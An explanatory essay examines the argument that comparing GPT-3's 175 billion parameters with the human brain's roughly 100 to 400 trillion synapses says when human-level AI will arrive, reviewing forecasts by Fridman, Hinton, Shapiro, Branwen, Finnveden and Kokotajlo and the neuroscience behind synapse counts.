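# Comparing GPT-3's parameter count with the synapses of the human brain as an argument about AI timelines

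## What does it mean to compare GPT-3's parameters with the brain's synapses?

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. OpenAI announced it in May 2020. It has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how the program behaves. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal to one another. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, compared the two figures within months of the announcement, as did others. Many people took the comparison as a forecast. They reasoned that if a network several hundred times smaller than the brain could already write plausible prose, a network as large as the brain, and perhaps an AI about as capable as a person, might be only a few enlargements away. Researchers call estimates of when AI will match human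 abilities "AI timelines", and this is one of the simplest arguments for a short timeline.

### Parameters

Our World in Data's *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) defines parameters as a model's learnable variables or weights, which training adjusts to improve its performance. Heaven (2026), in *LLMs contain a LOT of parameters. But what’s a parameter?*, repeats the usual comparison to dials and levers, then gives a plainer one from school algebra, in which the letters in 2a + b are parameters and assigning them values gives a result.

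An artificial neuron, the small calculation that engineers repeat many times over to build a neural network, works in much the same way. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, adds one further number called the bias, and passes the total through a simple rule that produces a single output. Take a neuron with three inputs, 1, 2 and 3. Let its weights be 0.5, −1 and 0.8, and its bias 0.1. The total is

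(1 × 0.5) + (2 × −1) + (3 × 0.8) + 0.1 = 1.0

A common final rule is to keep a positive total and replace a negative one with zero, so this neuron's output is 1. If the second weight changes from −1 to −1.6 while the inputs stay the same, the total drops to −0.2 and the output becomes 0. The neuron has four parameters, three weights and a bias. The inputs don't count as parameters because they differ with every piece of data, whereas parameters keep their values once training ends.

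Training is the search for good parameter values. A computer runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output, works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have reduced that error, and adjusts each one slightly in that direction. It repeats this a great many times with more examples.

This arithmetic is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of FLOP per second. Leaving aside the final rule, the neuron above takes three multiplications and three additions, or six FLOP, which is two per weight.

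Parameter counts grow quickly because every connection needs its own weight. A layer of 1,000 neurons that each take in the outputs of 1,000 others has a million weights and a thousand biases. Early networks were much smaller. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield worked with a network of 30 nodes, each connected to every other. It had 435 connections and fewer than 500 parameters.

The University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows* gives a rough breakdown of the parameters in a typical mid-sized dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text. About 38 per cent are in the attention layers, which combine information from different places in the text. About half are in the feed-forward layers, which process each piece of text separately and consist of neurons much like the one above. Most of the rest form a table that converts each piece of text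 into a list of numbers.

### Synapses

The brain has more than eighty billion nerve cells, or neurons. A neuron collects signals from other neurons, and if their combined effect is strong enough, it fires, sending an electrical pulse along a fibre called the axon. The pulse reaches other cells through synapses.

At a chemical synapse, the pulse causes the sending cell to release a chemical, which drifts across a gap of about 20 nanometres and binds to receptors on the receiving cell. Depending on the chemical and the receptor, this makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. At an electrical synapse, current flows directly from cell to cell through connecting channels.

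Synapses differ in strength, and experience can change the strength of each one. When two connected cells are active at the same time, the connection between them tends to grow stronger, and neuroscientists widely regard this change as part of the physical basis of learning and memory. Synapses resemble parameters in this respect, because both are adjustable, determine how strongly one unit affects another, and store the results of learning. A brain with 100 trillion synapses would have somewhat more than a thousand per neuron, but the total is uncertain and some estimates are several times higher.

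### The resemblance between the two

Parameters resemble synapses because artificial neural networks began as models of the nervous system. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a mathematical model of the nervous system as a network of simple units, each of which adds up its inputs and fires if the sum reaches a threshold. They showed that such units, suitably connected, could carry out any logical function. These units did not learn. The psychologist Donald Hebb later proposed that learning strengthens the connections between neurons that are active together.

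Later researchers put the two ideas into computer simulations. *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' popular account of the Nobel Prize in Physics that Hopfield and Hinton shared, explains that nodes with different values represent the neurons, and connections that can become stronger or weaker represent the synapses. In the worked example, the inputs correspond to signals arriving from other cells and the weights to the strengths of the synapses. The weight of −1 acts like a synapse that discourages firing, and the bias, much like a cell's firing threshold, shifts the point at which the neuron responds.

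Lex Fridman, a podcast host and AI researcher, says in his short video *GPT-3 vs Human Brain* that the synapse is the "loose inspiration" for a network's weights. Comparing parameters with synapses was never a claim that an artificial neuron reproduces a living one.

### GPT-3

GPT-3 was the third in a series of language models that OpenAI built to roughly the same plan. Language models process text in units called tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words, or punctuation marks. Lambda's *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* gives a rule of thumb of four characters per token, which is a little shorter than the average word. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens. By Lambda's count, about 180 billion came from a filtered copy of the public web, 55 billion from a second collection of web pages, 46 billion from two collections of books, and 10 billion from Wikipedia.

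GPT-3's training compute, the total number of operations used in training, was 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, or 314 followed by 21 zeros. Multiplying 175 billion parameters by 300 billion training tokens gives 5.25 × 10^22, so training took about six FLOP per parameter per token. Two of the six are the multiplication and addition from the worked neuron, and the other four are then used to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

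GPT-3 drew attention for its increase in size. It was 117 times larger than GPT-2, which was released in 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, and about ten times larger than any earlier dense language model. Its behaviour had noticeably changed too. Given a few examples of a task in its input, such as translation, simple arithmetic or unscrambling anagrams, GPT-3 could often continue the task with no further training. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen reported his surprise that so large an increase in size had not run into the diminishing returns many had expected.

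### The argument, step by step

People who make the comparison seldom spell out everything it depends on. Written in full, the argument has six steps:

1. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters.
2. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses.
3. A parameter does roughly the work of a synapse.
4. A network's ability rises with its number of parameters.
5. Parameter counts are growing fast, so a brain-sized model, one with about 100 trillion parameters, is near.
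6. A brain-sized model would be about as capable as a person.

Writers usually assume the equivalence in step 3 without comment. In a 2020 interview, MIT Technology Review's *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton*, Hinton says the brain has "about 100 trillion parameters, or synapses" and calls GPT-3 a thousand times smaller. The equivalence there rests only on the word "or". Technically's *model parameters*, a current online glossary, describes synapses as "the biological equivalent of parameters" without qualification.

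The obvious evidence in 2020 for a link between size and ability was the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Branwen interpreted that difference through the scaling hypothesis, the broader view that intelligence comes from simple units and simple learning rules applied to varied experience at a large enough scale. If this is right, existing networks differ from human-level ones mostly in size, along with the data and computation that size requires. The hypothesis does not by itself specify what size is enough. The synapse count seems to provide that number, which helps explain its appeal.

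GPT-1, released in June 2018, had 117 million parameters. GPT-3, released less than two years later, had about 1,500 times as many.

The claim about ability in step 6 is stronger than the one in step 4. Even if a larger network is always better, a network might not match a person when its parameter count matches the brain's synapse count. Human-level ability might arrive at a tenth of that size or ten times that size, or it might need something that more parameters alone would not provide. Forecasting a date requires linking a particular level of ability to a particular size, and only step 6 does that.

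### The size of the gap

The ratio of the brain's synapses to GPT-3's parameters depends on the estimate of the brain's synapse count. With 100 trillion synapses, the brain has 571 times as many synapses as GPT-3 has parameters. Hinton's factor of a thousand is this ratio rounded to the nearest power of ten, and it would be exact if the brain had 175 trillion synapses. At 1,000 trillion, the upper figure that Fridman mentions, the factor is about 5,700.

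Those factors sound smaller when measured in successive enlargements, because each one multiplies what came before. They can be measured in orders of magnitude, which are factors of ten, or in scale-ups, which are enlargements from one model to its successor. The scale-up from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was a factor of 117. The number of scale-ups of that size needed to close a gap is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of 117, so a gap of 571 takes 2.76 ÷ 2.07, or about 1.3.

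| Synapses in the brain | Brain's synapses ÷ GPT-3's parameters | Tenfold enlargements needed | Enlargements of 117 times needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion (10^14) | 571 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 175 trillion (1.75 × 10^14) | 1,000 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 trillion (10^15) | about 5,700 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

Scaling GPT-3 up by another factor of 117 would have produced a model with about 20 trillion parameters, a fifth of 100 trillion. Doing so again would have produced about 2,400 trillion, well above the highest synapse count in the table. On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold difference in the number of synapses therefore adds only about half a scale-up. To someone who had just watched OpenAI complete one scale-up in little more than a year, even the highest count could look close.

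Every figure in the table assumes that one parameter is equivalent to one synapse, and changing that ratio affects the result as much as changing the synapse count does. If a synapse is equivalent to ten parameters, a network would need 1,000 trillion parameters to match even the lowest count of 100 trillion synapses, and GPT-3 would be about 5,700 times too small. If one parameter is equivalent to ten synapses, 10 trillion parameters would be enough. GPT-3 would then be only 57 times too small, a smaller factor than the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

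## Who turned the comparison into a forecast, and how much did it weigh?

Long before GPT-3, people used the brain's size to predict when human-level AI would arrive, though they usually compared computing power rather than parameters. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec projected that a computer costing about $1,000 would rival a human brain in the 2020s, after computers at that price had progressed from lizard-level to mouse-level power in the 2010s. He thought powerful enough supercomputers would exist earlier, but their owners would use them for physics simulations, and AI researchers would have to wait until that much power became cheap.

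A year later the computer scientist Jim Gray poked fun at Alan Turing's older version of the idea. Gray noted that, on an optimistically low estimate of the brain's computing power, desktop computers should already have been about as intelligent as a spider or a frog, and supercomputers should have been approaching a person. They weren't, so he concluded that something fundamental was missing. Branwen, who retells both episodes in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, answers that nobody had tried, because no supercomputer's owner would have let neural-network researchers occupy it for years. On either account, powerful hardware wasn't enough without the right program. GPT-3 was a program that already worked, and anyone could compare its parameter count with the brain's number of synapses.

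### Fridman's price

In *GPT-3 vs Human Brain*, a video from 2020, Fridman asks how well a language model would perform if it had as many parameters as the brain has synapses, and estimates the cost of training one. He starts from a figure of $4.6 million for training GPT-3, based on the company Lambda's tests of rented cloud hardware. If cost rises in proportion to size, which assumes the larger model is trained on the same amount of text, a model with 100 trillion parameters, 571 times as many as GPT-3, would have cost $2.6 billion to train in 2020.

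Fridman then projects how the cost would fall. An OpenAI study had found that the efficiency of training neural networks had doubled every 16 months for seven years. That is three doublings every four years, so the cost falls to an eighth in that time, reaching $325 million in 2024, $40 million in 2028 and $5 million in 2032, about what GPT-3 had cost. But the trend describes the falling cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, and Fridman wrongly applies it to the cost of training a fixed number of parameters.

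Fridman claims that 100 trillion parameters might be enough for "some magical performance", but he names no year for human-level AI. He allows that the synapse count may be too low and that approximating the brain's intricate structure might take a "much, much larger" network. He also mentions that performance improves with size according to a power law, so each further gain requires a larger increase in size than the one before. He called the imagined model GPT-4HB, and a later rumour gave the real GPT-4 the same number of parameters.

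### Hinton's ratio

At an MIT Technology Review conference on 20 October 2020, Hinton said that GPT-3 was a thousand times smaller than the brain. The magazine published the conversation two weeks later. The interviewer had asked whether deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, would be enough to replicate all of human intelligence. Hinton thought it would, provided researchers made "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs". He gave the transformer, the 2017 network design used by GPT-3 and most other language models, as an example of a past breakthrough. He particularly wanted new ones in getting large patterns of neural activity to carry out reasoning.

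Hinton added only afterward that the field also needed "a massive increase in scale", and he gave the ratio to show how much larger models still had to become. GPT-3 was producing plausible text, he said, and was "still tiny compared to the brain". The ratio matters less in his answer than in the six-step argument. He used it to support the claim that size was one of the things missing, and he attached no date to it.

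When the interviewer asked whether scale meant bigger networks or more data, Hinton said both, and added that people have a huge number of parameters compared with the amount of data they receive. A network could therefore match the brain in size and still learn in quite different conditions. He later drew almost the opposite lesson from the same two numbers. He took the smaller network's abilities as a sign that it made better use of each connection than the brain did.

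Slashdot, a technology news forum, brought the interview to a wider audience the same day with a repost titled *AI Godfather Geoff Hinton*, and readers there challenged the comparison. One objected that a brain is far more complex than its synapse count suggests, because each synapse has many properties of its own. Another preferred to compare neurons, and set 100 billion in the brain against 16 million in what he took to be the largest network, a gap of about 6,000 times. He judged human-level AI to be a long way off. These anonymous comments are not evidence about the brain, but they show that changing the unit of comparison was enough to make an encouraging ratio look discouraging.

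### Shapiro's date

David Shapiro, a systems engineer, went further than Fridman or Hinton and predicted when models would have as many parameters as the brain has synapses. In *Moore's Law, but on Spice* (February 2021), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each to get 700 trillion synapses. He started his projection from Google's Switch Transformer, released that January with 1.6 trillion parameters. He thought recent growth was too fast to last, so he assumed that the largest models would only double in size each year, which would take them past 700 trillion parameters by 2030.

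Shapiro called the equivalence between a synapse and a parameter a "big 'if'" and admitted that he could be wrong by an order of magnitude in either direction. He thought this hardly mattered, and within his model he was right. A tenfold error takes only 3.3 doublings to make up. His own tables, which also include a version with fourfold yearly growth, give these years for passing the brain:

| Parameters needed to match the brain | Size doubles each year | Size quadruples each year |
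|---|---|---|
| 70 trillion | 2027 | 2024 |
| 700 trillion | 2030 | 2026 |
| 7,000 trillion | 2034 | 2028 |

A hundredfold difference in the estimate for the brain moves the date by seven years in one column and four in the other. The forecast is therefore not very sensitive to that estimate, which looks like its weakest step, but it depends heavily on steady growth. Shapiro's evidence for steady growth was two years in which models grew unusually fast.

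Shapiro also started from a high parameter count. The Switch Transformer is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Branwen had already argued that such models are not comparable to dense ones like GPT-3, because most of their parameters do little. If Shapiro had started from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters in 2020 and doubled the count every year, it would have passed 700 trillion in 2032, about two years later than he forecast.

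He doubted that size alone would suffice. He thought transformers would contribute to machine cognition but not be its basis. He said they had no lasting memory of a conversation, could not think about their own thinking, did not pursue goals, and did not understand other people's minds. He also compared the 10 watts that a brain uses with the 20,000 watts of a single large AI chip. He thought human-level cognition would probably come partly from joining several specialised networks. Yet these reservations did not affect the date he used. When he discussed the consequences, he asked the reader to suppose that human-level intelligence arrives by 2030, the year his table gives for the parameter count.

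### Branwen's curves

Fridman, Hinton and Shapiro all addressed a general audience. Among people who followed AI closely and worried about its risks, Branwen's essay was one of the fullest early arguments that GPT-3 should change expectations, and it barely uses the synapse count.

Branwen argues mainly from *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. He had expected diminishing returns to show by about 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 stayed on the curve that OpenAI's researchers had fitted to much smaller models. In the version he uses, loss is 2.57 × C^−0.048, where C is the training compute in units of about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. GPT-3 used 3,640 units, which gives a loss of 1.73, compared with about 3.3 for GPT-2. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by about 0.9, so a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would reach about 1.24.

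The rest of the argument is about money. He put the cost of training GPT-3 at roughly $5 million, a lot for a university department but very little for a government or a large company. Even with no improvement in methods, models with trillions of parameters would cost perhaps $10 million to $100 million. He reasoned that if the curve continued and the next few models were affordable, somebody would probably pay for them.

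In a footnote, Branwen estimates the distance to human performance from prediction error. He guesses that GPT-3 makes about twice the error of a person predicting the same text, which puts human loss near 0.86. The formula reaches that value at 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, or about 7 × 10^29 FLOP. If the compute of the largest projects kept doubling every 3.4 months, as it had for some years, a run of that size would arrive in 2027. Alternatively, falling costs would cut the price of the run from $10 trillion in 2020 to about $1 billion in 2038.

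Branwen himself calls the extrapolation irresponsible. The estimate of human loss rests on patchy comparisons, including a human score that OpenAI published without a source. The curve is also so flat that a small change in the target loss greatly changes the compute required. If human loss were 0.95 instead of 0.86, the formula would give about an eighth of the compute.

The essay discusses brains mainly through Moravec's forecasts about the price of computing power, which Branwen thought were holding up. In passing, Branwen calls current systems "insect-brain-sized" and observes that human brains look much like enlarged primate brains. He also quotes Hinton's joke that GPT-3's performance suggests the answer to "life, the universe and everything" is 4.398 trillion parameters. That number is 2 to the 42nd power, a reference to the answer 42 in Douglas Adams's comic novel, and has nothing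 to do with synapses.

### Finnveden's extrapolation

Forecasters want to know what a model with lower loss could do. Lukas Finnveden addressed this question in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), published on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI timelines takes place. Finnveden projected forward the scores that OpenAI had reported for eight models of different sizes on a large set of tests, including translation, general knowledge, arithmetic and unscrambling words.

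He did not simply draw a line from model size to score. OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed, so the small ones were unusually good for their size and a line through the points would have understated what further growth could bring. He took a longer route:

1. He grouped the tests into 11 categories and rescaled each so that guessing scored zero and the best possible performance scored one.
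2. He plotted the scores against each model's loss and extended the trend, once as a straight line and once as an S-shaped curve that flattens near the top.
3. He used OpenAI's published scaling laws to work out how many parameters, how much text and how much training compute each level of loss would require.

Finnveden judged that near-optimal scores would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute, which would have cost about $1 billion in 2020. He thought it more likely than not that five or six orders of magnitude would be enough. By his rule that training compute grows as model size to the power 1.74, that much compute would train a model between several hundred and a few thousand times the size of GPT-3. That range includes the brain's 200 trillion synapses, which he marked with a line on his graph and described as "approximately analogous" to parameters.

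Finnveden also drew a line at Ajeya Cotra's median estimate of how many parameters a transformative model would need. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Cotra, a researcher who had just circulated a draft report on AI timelines, had started from the computation that a brain performs. The benchmark trends approached their ceiling close to her median, which Finnveden called "some evidence for the median being roughly right".

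This reading of the agreement depends on a further assumption from Cotra's model. Tasks differ in how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has helped. For GPT-3 a single token is enough, which takes a person about a quarter of a second to read, while a skill such as learning how to learn might require days. Cotra's model assumes that a network needs about the same number of parameters to match people at either kind of task, and that only the training requires more computation. If so, models would need about the same size for long and difficult work as they need to master short language tests. Finnveden was unsure whether this way of measuring tasks was coherent.

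The agreement was also likely from the start, because Cotra's 80 per cent interval spanned more than six orders of magnitude, from 3 × 10^11 parameters, hardly more than GPT-3 had, to 10^18. Almost any extrapolation that required substantial growth would have landed inside it. Finnveden's best guess was also that a model that mastered all the tests would still be much worse than people at many important tasks. He expected it to automate customer service and some office and research assistance, but probably not most of the economy.

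The benchmark trends had an advantage over the line at 200 trillion because researchers could check them against new models before any model came near the size of a brain. Finnveden (2023) collected the original post and two follow-ups that compare its projections with the results of PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4, language models that Google and OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023.

### Kokotajlo's brain-sized network

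Daniel Kokotajlo used these results to argue for a shorter timeline than Cotra's. Cotra's forecast depends on how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and her best guess was about even odds that 10^35 FLOP would be enough. That is roughly a trillion times what GPT-3 used, or 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Kokotajlo asked readers to imagine what AI companies would have built by 2020 if computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016.

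One of his five imagined projects is a network the size of a human brain. He enlarges AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, from about 10^8 parameters to about 10^15 and trains it on thousands of other games and on internet text. Following Branwen's estimate, he says that a transformer of that size would need only about 10^30 FLOP to predict text as well as a person does. He calls it a "curious coincidence" that the network would reach human-level performance just as it reaches the size of a human brain.

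A footnote to the same essay considerably weakens the coincidence. Finnveden had pointed out that Branwen's estimate relied on a single test and that it assumed GPT-3's successors would improve on that test more slowly than existing models had. At the faster rate, models would match people on the tests most like plain text prediction at about 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times less than Branwen's estimate. By Finnveden's rule relating size to compute, a model trained with that much compute would be about fifty times smaller than the brain-sized one.

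Kokotajlo kept his general impression because Finnveden's projection ended up near the brain's size. But Branwen and Finnveden had both extended OpenAI's scaling laws from the same few GPT-3 models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be. Finnveden and Kokotajlo also used different sizes for the brain. Finnveden put it at 2 × 10^14, while Kokotajlo's seven orders of magnitude imply 10^15.

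Kokotajlo put the probability that 10^35 FLOP would be enough at 90 per cent, against Cotra's 50. He calculated that even someone who said 80 per cent should expect transformative AI around 2040, whereas Cotra's median was around 2050. The brain-sized network accounts for only part of this change, because it was one of five projects he considered. The others were a language model of 10^17 parameters, a hundred times larger than the brain-sized network; a simulation of evolution; a detailed simulation of nerve cells; and an automated search for engineering designs. He found it hard to imagine all five failing, and would have even if no network had matched the brain in size.

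In the comments, Kokotajlo later listed ways they might fail, beginning with the possibility that the scaling laws would break. He put the chance that progress would level off within the next six orders of magnitude of compute at perhaps 20 per cent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that engineers do not usually build things much better than evolution has, and that reproducing the brain takes a lot of compute, so 12 orders of magnitude might be too few. Both used the brain as a benchmark, and it moved Shah towards a later date.

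### Did the ratio change anyone's forecast?

Hardly anyone has said publicly that the ratio of GPT-3's parameters to the brain's synapses changed their AI timelines. Kokotajlo comes closest. He was surprised to learn that AlphaStar had about a tenth as many parameters as a honeybee has synapses, and thought this put the program's abilities in perspective, including its tendency to fall for the same trick repeatedly. But he revised his view of AlphaStar and did not mention a date.

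Kokotajlo had argued for the brain as a milestone two months earlier, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). Its main argument is that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that AI will be hard to build, because evolution tends to produce complicated and efficient organs even where a simple and wasteful design would do. He offered only "weak evidence" that it was reasonable to anchor forecasts to a network with the size of a human brain and the experience of a human lifetime.

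Specialists later treated brain size as one forecasting method among several. A comment on Finnveden's 2022 follow-up, *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, describes two ways to get a timeline. One assumes that the decisive moment comes when someone trains a brain-sized model, and the other that it comes when models surpass people on a set of benchmarks. The research institute Epoch AI took the benchmark approach in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), using 36 model sizes across five orders of magnitude of compute. Overall scores rose fairly smoothly along an S-shaped curve as compute increased, and the institute judged extrapolation from compute a promising way to forecast AI capabilities.

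Forecasters had a practical reason to prefer benchmarks. Turning a parameter count into a date for human-level AI requires predicting what a model of that size could do. In December 2020, half a year after GPT-3, Branwen noted that almost no researchers would publicly predict which abilities a model with 1 trillion, 10 trillion or 100 trillion parameters would have, or at what size the missing abilities would appear.

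## How many synapses does a human brain have, and which should count?

People who compared neural networks with the brain used synapse counts ranging from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The numbers differ so much partly because nobody has counted the synapses in a whole human brain. Neuroscientists count them in tiny tissue samples and scale up, usually only to the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. Perception, language and planning all depend heavily on it.

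### Counting synapses in the neocortex

The usual figure of about 150 trillion goes back to researchers in Denmark. Tang, Nyengaard and colleagues (2001), in *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex*, estimated that five young men had an average of 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex. Tang, Nyengaard and colleagues (2003), in *Stereology of Neuronal Connections*, explained the method in full and gave an average of 165 trillion. They worked in five steps:

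1. They cut one hemisphere of each brain into slices, laid a grid of points over each cut surface, and counted the points that landed on cortex. From this they calculated the volume of the neocortex, which averaged 590 cubic centimetres for both hemispheres.
2. They took eight small blocks of tissue from random positions, two in each of the four lobes, and stained them to make the synapses visible under an electron microscope.
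3. They shaved each block into sections less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick and photographed the same spot in two neighbouring sections. They counted only the synapses that appeared in one section and were missing from the other.
4. They divided the count by the volume of tissue examined and corrected for shrinkage, because preparing the tissue had reduced its volume by 22 per cent. The result was 0.28 billion synapses per cubic millimetre.
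5. They multiplied the density by the volume. A volume of 590,000 cubic millimetres at 0.28 billion each gives 165 trillion.

The third step prevents double counting. The average synapse was about twice as thick as a section, so it usually appeared in more than one, and large synapses appeared in more sections than small ones. Counting every visible synapse would have included the large ones too often. Counting a synapse only where it ends includes each one once, whatever its size.

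The researchers counted an average of only 288 synapses per brain, or 1,440 across the five men. At the density they found, 288 synapses occupy a cube of cortex about a hundredth of a millimetre on each side, and each one counted represents more than 500 billion in the estimated total. Those totals ranged from 130 trillion to 193 trillion. In the 2001 paper, Tang and colleagues estimated that imprecision accounted for 66 per cent of the total variance, so real differences between people account for only a minority of that spread.

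They also checked whether synapses disappear after death, since up to two and a half days had passed before anyone preserved the men's brains. They kept the brains of a dog, a cow and three pigs under similar conditions for two days. Synapse density fell by 3.9 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

*Aging and the human neocortex* (Pakkenberg, Pelvig and colleagues, 2003), which summarizes this kind of research, gave the rounder figure of 0.15 quadrillion (150 trillion) synapses that many later writers quote. Pakkenberg also co-authored the 2003 methods paper, so this is probably the same result rounded down and should not count as independent confirmation.

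### Larger and newer samples

*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) reported on a far larger sample. Surgeons had removed a piece of temporal cortex from a 45-year-old woman to reach the source of her epilepsy. The team cut 1.05 cubic millimetres of it into 5,019 sections, photographed them, and trained software to recognise synapses.

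The software found 149.9 million synapses. People who checked its work found that it had missed 11 per cent of the excitatory synapses, which make the receiving cell more likely to fire, and 35 per cent of the inhibitory ones, which make it less likely to fire. After correcting for these and other errors, the team estimated that the sample held about 153 million.

The sample had 0.146 billion synapses per cubic millimetre, about half the Danish density. If the whole neocortex were like this sample, it would have only 86 trillion synapses. But the sample included some white matter, which is mostly nerve fibres and has few synapses. It also came from one region of one patient, and the team could not exclude subtle effects of long-term epilepsy or its treatment. Its neurons were about a third less dense than earlier researchers had estimated for temporal cortex. It had about 9,500 synapses per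 neuron, more than the 6,940 that Tang and colleagues had calculated.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have added measurements of density but no new total for the brain, and their densities are mostly higher than the Danish one:

- *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* (2025) covers the entorhinal cortex, a region closely connected with memory. The researchers analysed 8,605 synapses and found about 0.5 billion per cubic millimetre, with no significant differences between layers. They measured only the tissue between cell bodies and blood vessels, so their figure is too high for the cortex as a whole.
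- *Ultrastructural sublaminar-specific diversity of excitatory synaptic boutons in layer 1* (2025) gives 0.526 billion for the outermost layer of the temporal neocortex. Here the researchers did find very large differences between layers, which makes it risky to extend a count from one layer to the whole cortex.
- *Corpora amylacea and synaptic organization in the human brain* (2026) gives 0.33 to 0.47 billion for samples from three people whose tissue contained small deposits known as corpora amylacea.

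For a computer simulation of human cortex, *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (2024) uses an even higher density, 0.66 billion synapses per cubic millimetre throughout. Over 590 cubic centimetres, that would come to about 390 trillion synapses, while 0.5 billion per cubic millimetre would give 295 trillion. The neocortex could therefore plausibly have anywhere from about 90 trillion to 400 trillion. The Danish estimate is still the best candidate for a central estimate, because it comes from random samples of all four lobes, but it is more uncertain than its frequent repetition suggests.

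### Neurons and the 700 trillion figure

Shapiro got his figure of 700 trillion synapses by assuming that every neuron in the brain has 7,000. AI Impacts, which studies AI timelines, found the same calculation on Wikipedia and concluded in *Scale of the Human Brain* that it was probably a mistake. The average of 7,000 applies only to the neocortex, which has about a fifth of the brain's neurons.

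Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues, in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells* (2009), estimated the number of neurons in four men's brains. They broke down the tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei, marked the neurons' nuclei, and counted those in samples of the liquid. The brains had an average of 86 billion neurons, which were unevenly distributed. The cerebral cortex made up 82 per cent of the brain's mass but had only 19 per cent of the neurons, or about 16 billion. Most of the others, about 70 billion, were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement.

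The cerebellum has so many neurons because nearly all of them are granule cells, which are tiny and receive only about five synapses each. Its 70 billion granule cells account for only about 0.35 trillion synapses. The cerebellum also has about 15 million Purkinje cells, which are much larger and have 10,000 to 100,000 synapses each, adding 0.15 trillion to 1.5 trillion. The whole cerebellum has about 1 trillion synapses, less than 1 per cent of the total for the neocortex. Even if this estimate were several times too low, the cerebellum would add little to the brain's total.

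The brain's remaining regions together have perhaps a billion neurons, which would add 10 trillion synapses at 10,000 each. If the Danish density is right, a whole brain has roughly 160 to 175 trillion synapses. AI Impacts estimates "probably about 10^14", which is the same to the nearest power of ten.

The number of neurons is also uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that a sample of four brains only narrows the average for men to between 73 and 99 billion. The one other study he found used the same technique on five elderly women and gave an average of 67 billion, with no clear explanation for the difference. This uncertainty matters little for the Danish total, which depends on volume and density.

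Estimates that multiply neurons by synapses per neuron depend on the neuron count. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) compares three studies of the cerebral cortex, which found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. At 7,000 synapses per neuron, these give 71, 116 and 147 trillion synapses. But the figure of 7,000 assumes that the neocortex has about 165 trillion synapses and 24 billion neurons. If it has 16 billion neurons instead, the same number of synapses works out to about 10,000 per neuron.

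Higher figures for the brain are harder to trace. *Number of synapses in cortex*, an entry in Harvard's BioNumbers database of biological measurements, gives 360 trillion, from a 2005 review that used 29,800 synapses per neuron. The database's curators could not find that number in the source cited for it. AI Impacts found the range of 100 to 1,000 trillion on a website that gave no citation or explanation. *Bioinspired organic materials for seamless neurohybrid interfaces*, a 2026 review of materials for connecting electronics to nerves, gives the same range.

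### Synapses in childhood

The five men in the Danish study averaged about 22 years old, and small children have more densely packed synapses. *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* (1979) covers one layer of the frontal cortex in 21 brains, from newborn to age 90. Density rose during infancy to a peak at age one or two, about 50 per cent above the adult average, then fell until about age 16. It stayed level until people's early seventies and was slightly lower in the oldest brains.

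Children have more synapses than adults because the developing brain forms more connections than it will keep. Experience helps determine which ones survive, and those that are little used tend to disappear, a process called pruning. Synapses are 50 per cent denser in a toddler's brain than in an adult's, but the difference in total number is less than 50 per cent because the toddler's brain is smaller.

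The brain prunes synapses during the years when a person learns to speak, read and reason, whereas GPT-3 had the same number of parameters throughout its training. An adult count therefore understates how many synapses people have during much of their learning. A two-year-old also has more synapses than an adult in at least part of the cortex but is much less capable, so the number of synapses alone cannot determine ability.

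The adult density in the 1979 study was 1.1 billion synapses per cubic millimetre, four times the Danish figure. Part of the gap may come from the researchers' method of counting the outlines of synapses visible in sections. Tang and colleagues argue that such counts have no known relationship to the number of synapses in a volume of tissue. The change with age is more reliable than the absolute density, because the researchers treated young and old brains the same way.

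### Which part of the brain to compare with GPT-3

GPT-3 reads and writes text. A human brain also sees, hears, moves a body and keeps it alive, and much of its cortex does work that has no counterpart in GPT-3. Deciding which synapses to leave out affects the ratio of synapses to parameters far more than the dispute over synapse density does.

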